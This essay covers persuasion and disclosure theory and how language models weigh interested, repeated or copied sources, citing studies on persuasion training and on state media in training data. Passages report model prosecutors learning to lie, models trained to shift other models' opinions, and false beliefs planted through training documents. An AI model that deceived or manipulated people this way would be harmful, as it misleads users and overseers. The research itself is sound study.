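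Medical research comes closer to the commitment that the theory requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major biomedical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling anyone, and that companies must submit the designs of drug trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. A reader can look up the pass mark and check that nobody changed it. But registration doesn't stop the sponsor from choosing an easy pass mark. A manufacturer could follow every rule and still register the test that 43% of useless supplements pass, which would leave the reader no better informed than before.

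Sponsors also don't always report on time. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a finding by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre that only 40.9% of the trials due to submit results to the FDA in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year. A reader who finds a registered trial without a result knows the trial was planned, so the missing result is more suspicious than if the reader knew of no trial. But when most sponsors are late, a delay of a few months is weak evidence that the result was bad.

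Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that their theory needs less commitment than it seems to. If the reader knows which test the sender ran and the sender can't forge the result, hiding the result doesn't help, because the reader will assume the worst. In some cases readers see the test themselves, as when a software company offers a free trial version. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who has run the best test doesn't want to generate more information. Dai and colleagues study what happens when the sender can generate more information in private and hide the bad news.

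### Hidden tests after a public one

In Dai and colleagues' version, the sender publicly commits to one experiment and reports its result. It can then run more experiments in secret and publish whichever results it likes, but it can't forge any results. Only the sender knows how many extra experiments it can run, a number Dai and colleagues call its capacity. They have in mind drug companies, which must register trials before approval but can run unregistered ones afterwards. Merck, for example, delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

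Their main example has three possible actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. Suppose the sender is a supplement manufacturer, and an AI shopping assistant can leave the supplement out of its answer, say that it may help, or recommend it. The assistant leaves it out if the probability that it works is below 1/3, and recommends it if the probability is above 2/3. If the prior probability is 0.3, the manufacturer's best public test is one that every good supplement passes and that six in seven useless ones pass. A pass raises the probability to 1/3, which is just enough for the assistant to say "may help". This happens 90% of the time, so the manufacturer's average payoff is 1.8.

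Now the manufacturer secretly runs a conclusive test after a favourable public result. If the supplement works, it publishes the proof and gets a recommendation. If the supplement is useless, it says nothing and keeps its "may help" claim, so the hidden test seems to carry no risk.

But an assistant that knows about this possibility will interpret silence differently. Suppose half of all manufacturers can run one hidden test. As in Dye's model, silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, so it lowers the probability from 1/3 to 1/5, and the assistant leaves the supplement out. The public test that was just convincing enough no longer works, even for manufacturers with nothing to hide. Dai and colleagues prove that in this case no equilibrium gives the sender its full payoff of 1.8.

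A belief is called *non-credible* if some state it leaves possible would, if revealed, give the sender a better outcome than the belief does. In the example, the non-credible beliefs are those that put the probability that the supplement works between 0 and 2/3. At 1/3 the manufacturer gets a "may help", but proof that the supplement works would earn a recommendation, so the assistant has reason to wonder why no proof has appeared. At 3/4 the manufacturer already gets the recommendation, and proof would not improve its outcome.

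The possibility of hidden tests does not harm the sender if the receiver knows how many tests the sender can run. Suppose everyone knows that the manufacturer can afford exactly three more trials. It can run three trials that can't reveal anything and publish them all, which proves that it isn't hiding a fourth result. If the assistant thinks the manufacturer might be able to afford four, publishing three no longer proves this.

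The general argument compares senders with different capacities. A sender that can run one more test than another can copy everything the other does, then run a conclusive test and publish the result only if it helps. If the public test often leads to non-credible beliefs, each extra test therefore raises the sender's payoff by at least some fixed amount. The payoff can't exceed 3 in the example, so it can rise by that amount only a limited number of times. When the receiver considers many different capacities reasonably likely, the senders' average payoff is therefore lower than it would be under full commitment.

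If one capacity is almost certain, there is still an equilibrium in which the sender gets nearly its full payoff. With only two possible capacities, the outcome depends on the details, and Dai and colleagues give another example, with four actions, in which the sender loses nothing. Their theorems are about the sender's payoff, so they don't show how much better informed the receiver becomes when the sender loses.

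Hidden tests need not matter in the original supplement example. A posterior of 0.5 is already enough for the model to assert the claim, and an unfavourable result proves that the supplement is useless, so both beliefs are credible. The manufacturer can therefore still get 60% of claims asserted in some equilibrium, whatever the model believes about the manufacturer's testing capacity. But there may be other equilibria. If the model gives some probability to arbitrarily large capacities, it can assume the worst unless a published result settles the question. The manufacturer's best reply is then a perfect test, and the model asserts only the 30% of claims that are true.

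Language models often give graded answers, such as "some evidence suggests", so they are probably closer to the shopping assistant than to a judge who must convict or acquit. They also rarely have information on how many unpublished tests a company could have run. Under these conditions, a reader has good reason to ask why a company that published a moderately favourable result did not publish a stronger one. This is an inference from the theorems, and nobody seems to have tested it on web text.

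### Language models trained to persuade

A sender can now have a language model write its case, and several groups have used Bayesian persuasion to train or guide models for this. But the commitment that the theory assumes is usually missing. Hasani Balyani and colleagues observe that a language model giving advice generally speaks after seeing the facts, and it can't bind itself to a reporting rule that others can verify.

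Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, tried to supply that commitment. In one of three similar games, language models played prosecutor and judge, with a prior probability of 0.3 that the defendant was guilty. An algorithm searched for the best instructions for each side, such as what tone to use, without retraining the models. The judge saw the key parts of the prosecutor's instructions, which stood in for a public commitment. In the version closest to the theory, after ten rounds of search, the amount either side could gain by switching strategy had fallen to about 0.1. The prosecutor learned to describe guilty defendants accurately and to misdescribe some innocent ones, as in the manufacturer's best test.

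However, the prosecutor lied roughly as often when Li and colleagues removed the commitment. They suggest that reputation can replace commitment in repeated play. But a rational judge would ignore an uncommitted prosecutor in a single trial, so the result still makes it doubtful that the models behaved this way for the reason the theory gives.

When the same two models met repeatedly and the judge could remember earlier rounds, the prosecutor was honest at first, then lied more, then lied less after the judge retaliated. Li and colleagues compare this to bargaining, since a commitment achieves nothing if the receiver refuses to go along with it. *Information Bargaining* (2025) develops the same idea and argues that part of the sender's advantage comes from proposing first. The paper tested five language models on 62 settings with known theoretical answers, and only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1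 matched the theory well enough to use. Both behaved in long-term persuasion much as they did in bargaining tasks.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how far models could shift another model's opinion on 475 debatable claims. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, rated each claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive of seven senders, shifted its rating by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. Cheng and You then trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Training raised the shift this model produced over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

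The choice of receiver made a much larger difference. With a single message, the untrained small model moved Llama-3.1-8B by −0.01 points and Mistral-7B by 1.21. Training raised the effect on Mistral-7B to as much as 1.45, which shows that the new skill carried over to a receiver the model had never trained with.

These shifts also look too large for rational readers. If the seven positions divide the range of probabilities evenly, the concave envelope is always less than one point above the payoff curve, so no sender could raise a well-calibrated rational reader's position by a full point on average. DeepSeek-R1's shift of 1.27 points exceeds that limit. The positions may not be evenly spaced, but the simplest explanation is that the receivers didn't discount enough for a sender that always argued the same side.

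In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) included such mistakes in training. They built 1,102 games from trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Some small models practised as prosecutors against simulated courts that followed Bayes' rule. Others faced a mixture of courts, including ones that clung to their first opinion or overreacted to new evidence. The models trained on the mixture changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more on average, even when GPT-5-mini played the court. The court eventually sees all the evidence in these games, so a prosecutor can gain only from the order and the wording. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model prosecutor is similarly instructed to choose which evidence to present in each round and how to frame it. Both set-ups train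 a model to present evidence rather than to design a test.

A model can also claim a commitment it doesn't have. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models describe their own honesty within the message. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume an 80% chance that the seller would lie if the car were bad, then apply Bayes' rule and conclude that the buyer should accept. When the persuader had the relevant probabilities and payoffs, receivers accepted 82% of offers that included explicit calculations, 77% of those that made the same argument in ordinary prose, and about 60% of those that used other methods. Fine-tuning a model with 0.6 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 successful examples for each method raised its success rate with calculations from 51% to 95%.

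Nothing binds the seller to the 80%, and a seller who calls every car good could write the same sentence, so a rational buyer should treat it as cheap talk. He et al. also found that the statement about honesty contributed little. Removing it from DeepSeek-V3.1's messages lowered the success rate from 98% to 95%, while removing the calculations of probability and payoff lowered it to 88%. In a separate evaluation, several of the 25 volunteers, all with backgrounds in AI research, said they hadn't checked the calculations carefully but the numbers made the argument look very reasonable.

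On a web page, a manufacturer could quote a precise error rate for a test it never ran. A language model should therefore treat a quoted error rate as part of the manufacturer's claim until it can find the test's design somewhere the manufacturer can't edit, such as a trial registry.

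## Many sources: disagreement, copying and repetition

A trial registry is useful for checking a manufacturer's page because someone other than the manufacturer keeps it. Most other sources on the web have interests of their own, such as a competitor that wants readers to think the supplement is useless. A reader can sometimes learn the truth from two interested senders when neither would have revealed it alone. But extra pages add evidence only if they aren't copies, and it is often hard to tell whether they are.

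### Rivals with checkable evidence

With a single seller, unravelling requires readers to assume the worst about silence, and many don't. A rival can make this scepticism unnecessary. Suppose the manufacturer and a competitor both hold the result of the same conclusive test. Because their interests are opposed, the manufacturer will publish the result if the supplement works, and the competitor will publish it if it doesn't. Even a reader who draws no conclusion from silence then learns the truth.

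Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that this kind of competition can reduce or remove the reader's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Otherwise, competition isn't generally enough to protect an unsophisticated reader. A sophisticated and well-informed reader may not need competition, as in the furnace market.

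The mechanism fails when nobody wants a particular truth known. Two makers of the same supplement compete for customers, but both want readers to think it works, so neither will publish proof that it is useless. Rivals with different products can agree not to publish tests of each other's. Some truths have no advocate because nobody makes money by showing them, such as the fact that colds clear up just as fast without treatment.

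When budgets are unequal, silence from both sides is evidence against the better-funded side's claim. Suppose the manufacturer has a conclusive test with probability 0.9 and the competitor has one with probability 0.3, and neither publishes anything. If the supplement works, the manufacturer must have had no test, which has probability 0.1. If it doesn't work, the competitor must have had none, which has probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio of the silence is therefore 1/7, which lowers the probability that the supplement works from a prior of 0.6 to 0.18. A naive reader would leave it at 0.6 and assert the claim. With equal budgets the ratio would be 1, and ignoring the silence would be correct.

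A new source can also make existing ones publish less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study senders who each hold separate evidence. Suppose a manufacturer's private test leaves it thinking that the supplement has a 0.5 chance of working, while readers would assume 0.45 if it stayed silent. Publishing would raise readers' belief by 0.05, which is just worth the expense. If a second source will settle the question half the time, the manufacturer expects readers' belief to average 0.475 even if it stays silent. Publishing would add only 0.025, so it doesn't publish. Kartik and colleagues show that readers can lose more from this silence than they gain from the second source, even when the two senders have opposed interests.

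The effect reverses when hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. In 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A company that risks such a fine hides evidence only if readers' ignorance is worth more to it than the fine. A second source makes readers more likely to find out anyway, so the company has more reason to disclose. If neither disclosing nor hiding evidence costs money, the second source doesn't change what the first one publishes.

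### Biased senders without proof

Two senders who can't prove their claims may still reveal the truth if their biases point in different directions. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that this can happen however large the biases are. Suppose a visitor wants to know how good a seaside town's beach and restaurants are. If the hotels want to exaggerate only the beach and the restaurant owners want to exaggerate only the food, she can trust the hotels about the food and the restaurant owners about the beach.

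Biases are usually more mixed than this. Suppose the hotels want her to overestimate x by 0.3 and y by 0.1, and the restaurant owners want the reverse. She can take one number from each:

u = x + 3y from the hotels, and v = 3x + y from the restaurant owners

From these she calculates x = (3v − u)/8 and y = (3u − v)/8. If the true scores are 0.4 and 0.6, honest reports are u = 2.2 and v = 1.8. The hotels would like her to believe 0.7 and 0.7. But if they raise u by 0.8, her estimate rises to 0.9 for the restaurants and falls to 0.3 for the beach. These estimates are further from what the hotels want than the true scores are. Lowering u by 0.8 gives 0.5 and 0.3, which is just as bad for them. She chose the two numbers so that each sender can move her estimates only at right angles to its own bias.

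She needs to know the direction of each bias but not its size. In an earlier version of the paper, Battaglini (1999) also shows that this equilibrium resists collusion when, as here, losses are squared distances. If the hotels and restaurant owners agreed to mislead her together, at least one of them would gain by breaking the agreement.

The method fails when both biases lie along the same line, and it is sensitive to small errors when they nearly do. If the biases were (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.11), the visitor would have to work from 3x + 1.1y and 3x + y. A rounding error of 0.01 in either sum would shift her estimate of the restaurants by 0.1. The theorem covers this case, because it requires only that the directions differ, but a reader of real web pages couldn't use the method here.

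A second sender helps much less when only one fact is in question. If two tourist boards both want a visitor to have a higher estimate of the same beach, she can believe the lower of their two scores. Neither board can then raise her estimate alone, so honesty is an equilibrium. But the boards could agree to exaggerate together. Battaglini shows that the equilibrium also fails if there is even a tiny chance that a board has made an honest mistake. The lower score may then be the mistaken one, so a higher score raises her estimate and the boards have a reason to exaggerate again.

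Writers with a stake in the outcome may also say little about the subjects on which they would be most believable. Battaglini describes the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act, in which supporters of regulation concentrated on health and almost ignored the economy, while the car industry argued almost entirely about jobs. A reader applying the theory in its simplest form would have wanted the supporters to discuss the economy and the industry to discuss health.

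### When lying is possible but costly

False claims often carry some risk to a sender's reputation. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models senders who can misreport the facts but face a larger penalty for bigger lies. To see the penalty's effect with one seller, suppose a product's value to a buyer is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The buyer wants the product only if its value is above 0. The seller gains the value plus 0.5 from a sale, so it also wants to sell products that are slightly bad for the buyer.

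If a lie of size d reduces the seller's payoff by d², in the equilibrium that is best for the seller, every seller with a value between −0.25 and 0.25 claims 0.25, and the buyer buys. If that reduction is ten times as large, the range shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1.

Sanesi and Vaccari then add a sender with the opposite bias. The second sender limits how much the first can mislead the buyer, but it also tells lies of its own, which disappear as its penalty for lying grows. It therefore helps the buyer if that penalty is large enough. This comparison depends on which equilibrium people reach, since a very sceptical buyer can learn almost everything from one sender and may do worse with two. Sanesi and Vaccari select the equilibrium by the same rule in both cases, and under that rule a second sender always helps if the two are mirror images of each other.

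This suggests that a web critic who writes under a real name and could be sued for libel is more credible than an anonymous one.

### Rivals who choose the tests

The manufacturer's best test got the model to assert 60 claims in every 100 when only 30 were true. A competitor that wants as few assertions as possible can undo this by testing the supplements that passed and reporting which are useless. The competitor gains from a further test when the model's posterior is at least 0.5 but below 1, and the manufacturer gains when it is above 0 but below 0.5. One of them therefore has a reason to keep testing until the evidence settles whether each claim is true.

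A competing sender can add to the information others have provided but can't take any away, so an outcome lasts only if no sender prefers a more informative one. But *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that competition can either increase or reduce the information senders reveal. It also identifies the condition under which competing senders always reveal at least as much as colluding ones would. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) explains that each sender must be able, acting alone, to bring about any outcome in which the receiver knows more.

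A competitor that can't get the product or can't afford a trial doesn't meet this condition. If it can examine only one in three of the supplements that pass, the model asserts 50 of every 100 claims, and 20 of those 50 are false. A second manufacturer of the same supplement doesn't help, because it benefits from the 60% pass rate as much as the first does.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that when senders' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium typically reveals the whole truth, however many senders there are. *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) found in the laboratory that two senders revealed more than one sender did and that receivers earned more, but the senders still did not reveal everything.

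An AI assistant that reads pages one at a time and stops when it is satisfied also gives biased writers an incentive to keep it from reading further. In a model by Thordal-Le Quement, a receiver pays to consult each expert, and some experts secretly want to push her decision upwards. Those experts imitate honest ones to discourage her from consulting anyone else. As a result, she can be worse off when more experts are available or when consulting them becomes cheaper.

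### Letting opponents pick the sample

A reader who can't examine all the evidence can ask two opponents to choose a sample of it. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing jurors, or a few test cases from thousands of similar lawsuits. The procedure resembles two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses.

Suppose a shopping assistant wants to read 3 of 15 reviews. The manufacturer and a competitor have read them all and rank them in the same order, from most to least favourable. The manufacturer must sort them into one set of three and two sets of five, leaving two out, and the competitor then picks one review from each set. The manufacturer knows the competitor will pick the worst review in each set, so mixing good reviews with bad ones would waste the good ones. It therefore puts reviews 1 to 3 in the small set,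 4 to 8 in the next and 9 to 13 in the last. The competitor picks 3, 8 and 13, which are the middle reviews of the top, middle and bottom thirds. The sample is the same if the competitor sorts and the manufacturer picks.

In general, to choose k items from n = (2m + 1)k, one side makes a set of m + 1 items and k − 1 sets of 2m + 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other sample of the same size represents the pool better on three standard measures. One measure compares the share of the sample at or below each point in the ranking with the share of the pool at or below it, and takes the largest gap. This gap is m/n, or about 4% when the parties choose 12 items from 972. A random sample would need about 259 items to do as well on average.

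Courts sometimes let each side choose its own test cases rather than selecting them at random. Cohen and colleagues cite an analysis of litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, in which the cases plaintiffs chose differed significantly from a random selection.

The procedure works only if the parties have opposing interests. If a retailer that profits from sales took the competitor's place, the manufacturer could put the three best reviews in separate sets, and the retailer would pick all three. Both parties must also know the ranking. If only one does, it can sort the reviews into equal sets, and one review can be drawn at random from each. That party can then affect how much the sample varies, but not its expected average.

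The sample also can't make up for reviews missing from the pool. If the manufacturer has already had the bad reviews removed, the assistant sees a sample that accurately reflects only the remaining reviews.

### What a fifth page is worth

Suppose a favourable page appears for 60% of supplements that work and 20% of those that don't, so it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Five independent favourable pages have a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243, which raises the probability that the supplement works from 0.3 to 0.99. But if four of the pages are copies of the first, they would have appeared whenever it did, so the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability rises only to 0.56. A model that asserts claims only when their probability is at least 0.75 should say the supplement works in the first case but not in the second.

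Often a page has only some chance of being a copy. Suppose each of the four later pages copies the first with probability c and otherwise reports independently. Once the first page is favourable, each later favourable page has a likelihood ratio of

[c + 0.6(1 − c)] / [c + 0.2(1 − c)]

The *effective number of sources* is the number of independent pages that would have the same combined ratio as the five. It equals the logarithm of the combined ratio divided by the logarithm of 3.

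| Chance that each later page is a copy | Likelihood ratio of each later page | Effective number of sources | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 3.0 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 1.13 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |

With a 50% chance of copying, the original and the four later pages that agree with it should count as two sources. Copies always agree with the original and independent pages often don't, so a later page that agrees is more than 50% likely to be a copy. Counting three sources would be too many, because it assumes that only two of the four later pages are copies.

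The effect is stronger when the pages are either all independent or all copies of one page. Suppose a reader thinks these two cases are equally likely and finds five favourable pages. If the supplement works, the probability that all five are favourable is 0.6 if they are copies and 0.08 if they are independent. If it doesn't work, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.0003. Averaging the probabilities over the two cases gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, so the five pages are only slightly stronger evidence than a single page, which has a ratio of 3.

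### Signs of a common origin

Shared wording is the easiest sign of copying to check, and Waight and colleagues used it to find Chinese state articles in training data. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared truths, which independent writers could easily both report. If one writer in 100 would make a certain mistake, two independent writers would both make it in one case in 10,000. If one copies the other, they share it in one case in 100, so the shared mistake has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of copying. A page that repeats the Ballot Brief's mistake about Senator Jon Husted, for example, may well depend on that site.

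Ownership can reveal that pages have a common origin even when their wording differs. The Kalamazoo Beacon and its sister sites were registered at nearly the same time, which is hard to explain if they belong to separate newsrooms. But common ownership doesn't prove that pages share a source, since some newspaper groups have newsrooms that report independently.

Timing can also mislead. A burst of pages shortly after one original suggests copying, but many newspapers report an earthquake within the hour because they all learned of it at once. Citations, when writers provide them, can show whether pages were copied. Ten honest articles about the same clinical trial are still mostly evidence from one trial.

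AI makes shared wording a much less reliable sign of copying. A sender can have a language model rewrite one article fifty times, at almost no cost, so that no two versions share a long run of words. A program that looks only for matching text will count fifty sources. The sender can also publish the pages under different owners and dates. It is harder to fake knowledge that the original article didn't contain. If a page adds a detail that an official record confirms, its author probably had another source. A reader can therefore give a page full weight only when something in it suggests that its author had independent information.

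Treating five independent pages as copies is too cautious, because it leaves the probability at 0.56 when it should be 0.99. Discarding the whole group would be worse, since a competitor could then get an honest page discarded by copying it many times. Counting the group as one source prevents this, and removing duplicates from a training corpus applies the same idea.

### Conflict and repetition in the prompt

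When retrieved pages contradict each other, a model can at least tell the user. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting web passages on 100 contentious questions. They split each answer into separate claims and compared every claim with every passage. With the ordinary prompt, 51% to 54% of the claims were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. Liu and colleagues counted a passage as support even if it backed only part of a claim, so the models could have lowered this figure by qualifying their claims. Prompts that asked for balance changed the figure by less than two percentage points.

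Liu and colleagues also score how one-sided the evidence on a claim is, using the share of relevant passages that contradict it. One supporting and one contradicting passage give a score of 0.5. If the supporting passage appears nine times, the score falls to 0.1, so a sender could make a disputed claim look almost settled by copying one page.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models make this mistake. They used 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, building or other subject. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which version was right. The researchers built 7,440 such pairs and invented the sources too, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about real sources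 in training. They measured how much naming the sources shifted the probability of each answer, and showed every pair in both orders.

All the models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while traits such as a person's age or gender had only a weak effect. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the source a model named as more credible when asked directly was the opposite of the one it had favoured when choosing between tables.

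Schuster and colleagues then set a government table against a social media claim that had extra support of three kinds.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| In two tables, from two different users | 33.9 |
| In two tables, from the same user | 30.0 |
| In one table that named two users | 6.2 |

Whenever the claim appeared in two tables, all the models preferred it to the government's version. But a second copy from the same user adds no evidence, so it should not affect the answer. In the first and third cases, two users make the same claim, so a rational reader would treat those cases alike. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many people supported the claim.

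Instructing the models to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to answer as the original model did without repetition, even when a table was repeated. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced repetition bias by up to 79.2%. That reduction came in tests of government tables against tables with no source, where the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The reduction was 78.3% when the opposing source was a social media user. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

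The fine-tuned model learned to discount identical tables, which are much easier to recognise than fifty paraphrases of one article. The tests also forced the models to choose between two answers when they had too little information to decide. In a separate test that let them decline, most models still answered more than half the time.

Both studies put the conflicting text in the prompt, so their results apply to retrieval. They don't show how much weight a model gives to a claim that appeared many times in its training data.

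## What language models do with interested sources

When two pages about a supplement are in the prompt, a researcher can swap them, rename their sources and see how the model's answer changes. The effect of pages in the training data is harder to study, because nobody can easily trace an answer back to particular pages. Whether a model gives a manufacturer's page less weight than a laboratory's depends on what training rewards.

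### Prediction and belief

A language model learns by predicting the next word of each document. Training raises the probability the model gives to the word the author wrote, whether or not the author was right.

This gives the model a reason to learn who writes what. Suppose half of all pages about supplements come from manufacturers, who always report success, and half from disinterested laboratories, which are right 90% of the time. If 30% of supplements work, 34% of the laboratory reports are favourable, and so are 67% of all pages. A model that can't tell the writers apart does best by assigning a probability of 67% to a favourable verdict on every page. Its average error is 0.91 bits per page, measured as −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the page's actual verdict. A model that recognises the writer can assign 100% for manufacturers and 34% for laboratories, which cuts the average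 error to 0.46 bits.

Knowing something about the truth also helps a model predict text. Laboratories that test the same supplement tend to agree, because their results depend on whether it works. One favourable laboratory report raises the chance that the next will be favourable from 34% to 74%, while a manufacturer's page leaves it at 34%. To predict laboratory reports as well as possible, a model must ignore the manufacturer's page, as a rational reader would.

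But users want to know whether the supplement works, and nothing in the training objective requires the model to answer as a laboratory would. If its answers matched the typical web page, it would say the supplement works far too often. So a model can accurately represent a source's slant and still repeat it.

After this stage, developers train the model further by having people or automated graders reward good answers. This could teach the model to answer as a disinterested source would. But graders can reward accuracy only when they know the truth, and readers rely on interested sources most when they don't know the truth themselves. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) attributes failures such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, to training that rewards what people prefer and neglects the strategic side of communication.

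"Belief" here is shorthand for how a model behaves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test whether a model uses a claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity when processing the claim resembles its activity for true statements. In one example, they trained a model on documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write software for a smart oven. A model that had only learned to recite the claim might still program the oven for 350°F.

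Models given false claims in the prompt used them in related tasks but often gave them up under pressure, and the models' internal activity differed from that for true statements. When models learned false claims from training documents, they often used them in related tasks, kept to them under pressure, and showed internal activity similar to that for true statements. An interested source may therefore affect a model more deeply through training than through text retrieved into the prompt.

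### Following state media from the corpus to the answer

Waight and colleagues' work on state media is the most complete attempt to trace this effect for real senders. Its six studies differ a good deal in what they can prove.

The first was the search of CulturaX, where matches with the state's articles were most common in political text. The share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, and was close to the average of 1.64% among documents about football or the weather. The earlier 41 to 1 ratio to Wikipedia counted only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched the whole corpus for Wikipedia's text, as they had for the state's articles, the ratio was 12 to 1.

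Companies don't publish the full training data of their commercial models, so the researchers next tested the models themselves for traces of the state's articles. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of those articles, gave each model the first half of each phrase, and counted near-exact completions. Claude and GPT models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases common on the Chinese web. The text was therefore probably in their training data, but completing a phrase doesn't show that a model treats it as true.

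Only the third study changed the training data and observed the result. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They continued its training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web text. They then taught each version to follow instructions and asked it 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons, compared with the roughly half expected if the extra text had made no difference.

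All three sets made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from adding Chinese text of any kind. But scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news about similar events. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents still answered that it is, while the one trained on as many scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

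This is good evidence that state text can change a model's answers, but we can't infer from it how much state text has changed any commercial model's answers. In the experiment, scripted articles made up all of the additional text, whereas they are a small share of CulturaX. They were also added near the end of training, and later documents tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but these differences from commercial training remain.

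Models tend to draw most heavily on training text in the language of the question, so the researchers looked for the effect in commercial models by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers to hide the original language, and nine research assistants chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to China. When the question was about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese version 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for other questions. When a language model judged instead, the figure was 88.2% for answers from Claude Opus and 84.0% for answers from GPT-4o. The gap also appeared with questions that users had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

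Because the researchers chose the language of each question, they can say that the language caused the difference between the answers. It is less certain that state media caused it. Private Chinese writers may think better of their government than people who write in English do, and censors remove much of the criticism they might otherwise publish. Developers may also have trained their models more thoroughly in English. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This is some evidence of the state's influence because national pride wouldn't explain it, although private writers may share their government's view of its allies.

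The sixth study is correlational. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were similar or the local ones were more critical. Waight and colleagues didn't find the same trend when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the explanation isn't simply that some languages produce more favourable answers about any government. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and some of these differences could affect what people write about their governments.

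Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive on its own, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all together. The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect. Measuring its size in a commercial model would require retraining the model without the state's articles, which would be extremely expensive.

Their method doesn't depend on the text being false. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health communication also influences models' answers, and this influence may make the answers more accurate.

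A more favourable answer isn't necessarily less accurate, either. Loaiza (2025) compared six language models' ratings of press freedom with the expert ratings in the World Press Freedom Index. The models were generally harsher than the experts, and even the model closest to the experts was harsher more than 71% of the time. When a model's answers differ between Chinese and English, the English answer could be further from the truth.

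### What has changed in newer models

Waight and colleagues collected most of these answers between late 2023 and early 2025. They have since repeated three of the studies with the newest models available when the paper appeared in 2026. According to *Model Audit*, a page on their companion site, all nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The relationship with press freedom also persists, according to *Cross-National Audit*.

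*Memorization Evidence* shows that newer models complete more of the state's phrases from memory. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, so the increase doesn't mean that companies now use more state media. The researchers also changed the procedure by prompting the new models to continue each phrase without comment and allowing longer answers, both of which make a match more likely.

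They also changed how they treat refusals. In the original comparisons, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. The new version drops any question that the model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the Chinese-English comparison, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 22.5%. If models refuse the most sensitive questions, the remaining ones may understate the gap between languages. The old and new results agree on the direction of the gap, but a difference of a few percentage points between them would mean little.

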